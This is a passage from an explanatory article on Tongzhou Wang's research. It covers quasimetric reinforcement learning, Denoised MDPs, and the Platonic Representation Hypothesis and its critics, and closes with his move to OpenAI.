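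Wang and his co-authors proved that QRL recovers the optimal costs exactly if it can search all quasimetrics and the data cover the environment. For a network that only approximates quasimetrics, they allowed each step to exceed its cost by a small amount ε. The learned distance then lies between (1 + ε)C − √ε and (1 + ε)C, where C is the true cost, except for a share of state-goal pairs of the order of √ε times the average cost. The experiments used ε = 0.25. With that value and a cost of 1 per step, the bound on the share exceeds 100% once the average goal is more than two steps away, so the evidence for QRL at this setting comes from the experiments, not the proof.

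The program adds the constraint to the loss with a weight that rises when the distances across observed steps are too long. It also pushes less hard on distances that are already large, which keeps the training stable. To choose actions, it trains a second network to predict the vector of the next state. If the predicted and actual vectors are within δ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality ensures that the resulting error in the distance to any goal is at most δ. Accurate predictions over one step therefore keep this error small even for distant goals.

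### Tests of QRL

The group first used MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. They divided the car's position and speed into 160 × 160 states to compute the true costs. All methods learned from about 200,000 steps of random driving. The group then tested each agent from every state, with the hilltop and nine other states as goals. In maze2d, a set of three mazes, agents also learned from recorded data and had to reach a fixed goal or randomly chosen ones.

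The comparison included contrastive reinforcement learning, which pulls together states from the same recorded journey, and MSG, which trains up to 64 cautious value estimators. Diffuser generates whole journeys at once. Relabelling treats states an agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals. A score of 100 is the best possible in MountainCar and matches a hand-written controller in maze2d, where the figures are averages over the three mazes.

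| Method | MountainCar, hilltop | MountainCar, nine states | maze2d, fixed goal | maze2d, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.89 | 85.55 | 142.27 | 162.94 |
| QRL objective, symmetric distance | 96.13 | 73.27 | – | – |
| Q-learning, relabelled | 89.27 | 22.06 | – | – |
| Q-learning, relabelled, with a quasimetric | 96.33 | 85.53 | – | – |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 83.91 | 53.75 | 62.29 | 150.69 |
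| MSG, relabelled | 14.30 | 37.80 | 63.56 | 57.41 |
| Diffuser | 19.78 | 36.41 | 20.50 | 29.51 |

On MountainCar, most of the gain over ordinary Q-learning came from the quasimetric, since Q-learning with a quasimetric did as well as QRL. However, QRL's new objective helped it learn the pattern of distances between states sooner and in finer detail. A perfect planner limited to the steps in the data would have scored 69.22 on the hilltop and 75.89 on the nine states. QRL scored higher on both, so its network must have filled in useful steps that the random driver never took.

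QRL's overall lead in maze2d was large with a fixed goal and modest with random goals. But in the U-shaped maze with a fixed goal, it averaged 71.72, behind MSG without relabelling (101.10) and contrastive learning (95.11), though all three varied widely between runs.

In the online tests, agents controlled a simulated Fetch robot arm and gathered their own data. When they received exact positions, only QRL and contrastive learning managed the harder tasks of pushing and sliding an object. QRL needed 4.9 times less data for pushing and 2.7 times less for sliding. The new objective clearly mattered here, since DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements, was among the weakest methods even when the group added quasimetrics to it. DDPG has to estimate the costs of its current, imperfect policy, which need not obey the triangle inequality.

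### Random dynamics

QRL assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. If a door opens on one attempt in ten and each attempt costs 1, the expected cost of getting through is 10. But once the data contain a single success, QRL caps the distance at 1, as if the agent could choose to succeed. The optimal costs still form a quasimetric, so the error comes from the constraint on single steps. Wang and his co-authors noted that QRL still performed well in robot tests with camera images, which broke the assumption because an image doesn't reveal the full state.

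Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, a NeurIPS paper, proposed a method for random environments called Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD). It keeps the triangle inequality but measures distances from states and from state–action pairs, with two further conditions:

- d(s, (s, a)) = 0, so committing to an action costs nothing
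- exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ × the average of exp(−d(s′, g)) over the possible next states s′

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1. The triangle inequality and the condition on committing to an action together mean that the distance from a state can't exceed the distance after its best action. The averaging condition accounts for failures, so with γ = 0.99, the door that opens one time in ten is about 9.6 times as far away as a door that always opens. TMD starts from a contrastive estimate of distances under the recorded behaviour, then enforces these conditions. Myers and colleagues proved that this procedure reaches the optimal distances if the data include every state and action.

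They tested TMD on OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching from recorded data, in which some mazes have teleporters with random exits. In one such maze with a simulated four-legged robot, TMD succeeded 49.6% of the time and QRL 2.3%. When a simple moving point replaced the robot, TMD succeeded 29.3% of the time and QRL 8.6%, but GCIVL, an older method without a quasimetric, beat both with 44.4%. Randomness does not explain all of QRL's difficulties, because in a medium-sized maze without teleporters it guided a humanoid body to the goal in only 21.4% of trials, against 64.6% for TMD.

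Other recent work also uses quasimetric geometry. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) builds the triangle inequality into the distance formula, which removes the most computationally demanding constraint from training. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) cites both IQE and QRL.

### Denoised MDPs

The thesis's work on invariance came from an internship at Meta AI, where Wang worked with Zhang and Yuandong Tian. The other co-authors were Torralba, Isola and Simon Du of the University of Washington. The work was on world models, networks that predict how an environment will change and what rewards will follow. An agent can practise in a world model instead of the real environment. These models usually learn by reconstructing everything in the camera image, including irrelevant details.

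Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sorted information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The curtain | A bird that the movement scares away |
| Uncontrollable | The weather | A plane in the distance |

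The weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is best in any weather, so the best action depends only on the curtain. Some factors beyond the agent's control can't be safely discarded. A sailor can't control the wind, but it changes what each movement of the rudder and sails will do. The method therefore discards an uncontrollable factor only if it develops independently of the rest and its effect on the reward is added separately to theirs.

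The model divides its representation into three parts. Part x holds what the agent needs, y holds factors that develop on their own, and z holds things that other parts may influence but that influence nothing else and earn no reward. This division alone does not remove noise, because x could hold everything and leave the other parts empty. The training loss therefore makes information more expensive in x:

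loss = reconstruction error + α (Kₓ + βK_y + βK_z), with 0 < β ≤ 1,

where each K measures how much new information a part takes from the images. When β is small, the model lowers its loss by moving whatever it can out of x. The agent then learns its policy from x alone.

The main experiments used a simpler version without z because the full version took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. The simpler version removes the weather and the plane but may keep the bird, so these experiments tested only half of the sorting scheme.

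In the most elaborate test, a simulated robot sat at a desk facing a television that played ordinary videos, while the lights flickered and the camera shook. A button turned the picture greener, and the reward depended on how green it was. The model kept the robot arm, the button, a desk light controlled by the same button and the greenness of the screen. It treated the content of the videos, the camera movement and the room lighting as noise. Dreamer, a standard world model, kept everything, and Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), an earlier method for separating signal from noise, failed to separate them. The new model's policies generally earned the highest rewards. Its encoder was also the best starting point for training a network to read the robot's joint positions from images, ahead of an encoder trained with the alignment and uniformity losses.

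The group then averaged rewards over three simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using the same policy-learning method for all three models.

| Images | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 801.4 | 848.6 | 769.7 |
| Video background | 597.7 | 227.8 | 407.1 |
| Video background and noisy sensor | 563.1 | 212.4 | 261.2 |
| Video background and shaking camera | 254.1 | 98.6 | 151.7 |

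Dreamer was slightly better on clean images, where there was no noise to remove. With a shaking camera, CURL, which trains on randomly cropped images, did best, at 390.4. Cropping shifts an image much as a shaking camera does, so CURL had in effect trained on that kind of noise. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) credits Denoised MDPs with separating relevant from irrelevant information, but describes that method's results under distraction as moderate and more variable.

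Sorting by reward also ties the representation to one task, because a different reward could make the bird relevant. *CF-JEPA* (2026) works without reward data and divides the state only by whether the agent can control it. When the agent has to act, its world model receives an image of the goal and plans a route there.

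## Converging representations, the doctorate and OpenAI, 2024–2026

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Wang began to meet regularly with Isola, Brian Cheung and Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Isola's laboratory. They discussed how the growth of AI models might affect the models' representations. Larger networks trained on more data were getting better at many tasks, and nobody was sure why. About a year later the four decided to write a paper, according to the January 2026 Quanta Magazine article *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*.

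In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The four authors contributed equally to the position paper, which appeared at ICML 2024. Its name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world that produces them. Under this hypothesis, a model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text would come to represent the world in the same way, because their data come from the same world.

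### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can't compare the vectors of two networks number by number. The vectors may differ in length, and the fifth number in one has no particular connection to the fifth number in the other. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each input, they found the k inputs with the most similar vectors in one model, did the same in the other model, and counted how many appeared in both lists:

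score = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures and the language model the pictures' captions. If three of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a harbour belong to the ten captions closest to its caption, that pair scores 0.3. They called the average score "alignment", which is unrelated to the alignment of positive pairs in contrastive learning. Two models with identical neighbours for every pair score 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance.

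The group had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all inputs, near or far. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The group argued that it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar two unlike things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Critics later revisited the group's choice of measure.

The first comparison covered 78 vision models. The group measured how similarly the models represented 1,000 images of places and tested each model on 19 classification tasks. A task counted as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score. Models that solved more tasks were more alike, while weak models differed from each other in many ways. Much of the sample came from Wang's earlier research. Forty-nine of the models were small networks trained with the alignment and uniformity losses,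 47 of them on the realistic and synthetic image sets from *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*. Some of the variety among weak models may therefore reflect their unusual training images rather than their weakness.

To compare vision and language models, Huh tested 11 language models against vision models trained in five ways, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. He compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with their captions, matched best, but further training on image classification weakened the match. Language models that matched the vision models more closely also did better at common-sense reasoning and school mathematics.

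The scores were nevertheless low. The highest was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. This is far above chance, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

### Why models might converge

The paper gives three possible causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit a model that has to solve many tasks than a model that has to solve one. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, whereas two small models may miss it in different ways. Finally, neural networks tend to find simple solutions. The group expected this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large models from using their extra capacity to fit the same data in different, needlessly complicated ways.

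To describe where the convergence might end, they considered a simplified world made up of separate events. A contrastive learner treats observations close together in time as positive pairs and observations from random times as negatives. Under ideal conditions, the product of two of its vectors equals, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a) is how common event a is and P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose a and b each make up 10% of events. If nearby events were unrelated, the pair (a, b) would make up 1% of nearby pairs. If it makes up 5%, K is log 5, or about 1.61. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Swapping events for pictures or sentences only renames them, so the frequencies stay the same. A learner that sees the pictures and a learner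 that reads the sentences must then arrive at the same K for every pair.

The group tested for this effect using colours. They measured how often colours occur near each other in small photographs and arranged the colours so that frequent neighbours were close together. They made a second arrangement from language models' vectors for colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours.

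Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, proved a much stricter result for a much simpler kind of network. Their networks multiply the input by a series of matrices, with no non-linear steps:

f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in x.

Training changes the W matrices, while the outer matrices stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network. The two networks may have different depths and widths. They learn the same target from two versions of the data, each an invertible linear transformation of the same inputs. By the theorem, every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other exactly, apart from rotation and overall scale.

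Low error determines only the product of the weight matrices, so it does not by itself make the representations agree. With two layers of one weight each and a target product of 6, the weights could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, behaves approximately as if the loss included a penalty on the size of the gradient. In this example the squared gradient is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when both weights are √6. In wider networks, the same penalty rules out the solutions in which the representations disagree.

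The result depends on conditions that real systems don't meet. It assumes that one kind of input can be recovered from another by multiplying by a matrix, which isn't true of photographs and their captions. The proof also requires the errors that remain after training to be independent of the input, and it analyses the approximate loss instead of the training process. Within this setting, Ziyin and Chuang attribute the convergence entirely to the training method, not to the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. The theorem therefore shows that perfect convergence is possible but gives little support to the original explanation.

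### Limits the authors conceded

The paper's main claim is unconditional, but Huh and colleagues later proposed a more careful version, in which models converge if their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, the amount of information the inputs share limits how similar the representations can become. For example, a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and no picture easily conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from a reviewer. The argument about K strictly holds only if each observation determines the event behind it. As a preliminary test, the group used a language model to shorten detailed captions to various lengths and found that the longer captions matched the pictures better.

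"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also noted that robotics had not shown the same convergence, and that a system built for one narrow job may do best with shortcuts that reflect little of the world. Researchers' habits could produce some of the similarity, since many try to build models that imitate human abilities and use designs that suit the same hardware.

If the hypothesis is right, pictures should help train language models and text should help train vision models. The paper also suggests that language models may make fewer false statements as they grow, provided their training data are varied and complete enough.

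### Critics and retests

Alexei Efros, who had worked with Wang at Berkeley and on dataset distillation, is among the hypothesis's main critics. He has advised three of its four authors. He told Quanta Magazine that they were wrong, and pointed out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained much the same information by design. He argued that most of what people see is harder to put into words, which is why they visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago questioned whether the result would hold on more unusual data, and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubted that any simple explanation could cover systems with a trillion parameters. Isola agreed that the matter was far from settled, but defended the search for similarities, arguing that what models have in common explains more than how they differ.

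Efros and three co-authors then tested the measurements in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026). They argued that 1,024 pictures are too few to reveal fine detail. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models will choose it. In a collection of millions, the models might make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make.

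The scores fell sharply as the collection grew:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself was working. The score between vision and language also held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The original test used ten neighbours, about 1% of its collection, and 1% of a collection of 15 million is 150,000. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

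More detailed captions did not remove the difference. On photographs in a thousand classes, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level between vision models on CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure, but only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures. Longer captions helped up to about 100 to 250 words, after which added length had little further effect.

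Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures give higher scores to larger models even when the representations are unrelated. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the length of the vectors. Choosing the best-scoring pair of layers inflates the score further, because a model with 24 layers and another with 32 offer 768 pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and each time redid the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. They then counted as zero any real score that was no higher than the shuffled data would typically produce.

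After this correction, most of the convergence on global measures such as CKA disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which items are near each other. This is much weaker than the agreement in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, which covers the similarities between all inputs. Koepke and colleagues replied that even these neighbourhoods were coarse, because each again covered about 1% of the collection.

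The two sides also disagree about whether better language models still move closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia pictures. When they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the recent models did not follow the older models' trend, and alignment levelled off. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of the problem to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. It rose to 0.66 on DOCCI, which has careful human-written descriptions, and was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Caption quality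 therefore seems to matter more than length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with alignment, unlike in the original paper.

With clean captions, the highest scores between vision and language models passed 0.3, about twice the original maximum. They also exceeded the scores of CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained to match each other. Two vision models or two language models still agreed much more closely, at about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues also compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their results don't address the objection about fine detail. The evidence so far supports convergence on broad patterns of similarity, but not the original claim that models are approaching a single representation.

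Even a partial match between models' representations can be useful. In 2025 researchers found a way to translate one language model's sentence representations into another's. Isola has also co-written a paper on training with pictures and text that uses the overlap between the two.

### The doctorate and OpenAI

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Intelligent Agents via Representation Learning*, includes his work on quasimetrics and is separate from his 2022 master's thesis. Its exact date is uncertain. He gave MIT as his affiliation on the hypothesis paper in May 2024 and had moved to OpenAI by August 2025. His last academic papers, as listed in ML Anthology's *Wang, Tongzhou*, include a 2024 study of how the gradients of image classifiers relate to their robustness, a 2024 workshop paper on linking language to three-dimensional data, and the 2025 journal version of *Deep Augmentation*.

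On his home page, in a copy from August 2025, Wang describes his research at OpenAI as work on representations, decision-making and reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, published the same month, announced a system that sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. It lists Tongzhou Wang as a contributor but does not describe what each person did. The name could belong to someone else, but given the home page, it very probably refers to him.

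His starting date is less clear. OpenAI (2025) did not list him among the contributors to its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April, so he may have joined later or may already have been there working on something else. The latest firm evidence that he worked at OpenAI dates from August 2025. Quanta's January 2026 article identifies Huh as an OpenAI researcher but does not give Wang's current employer, and there is no sign that Wang has left OpenAI.

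On his home page, Wang describes representation as the link between learning, adaptation and capabilities. He also outlines two paths to generalist agents, which can handle many different tasks. He has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or governance.
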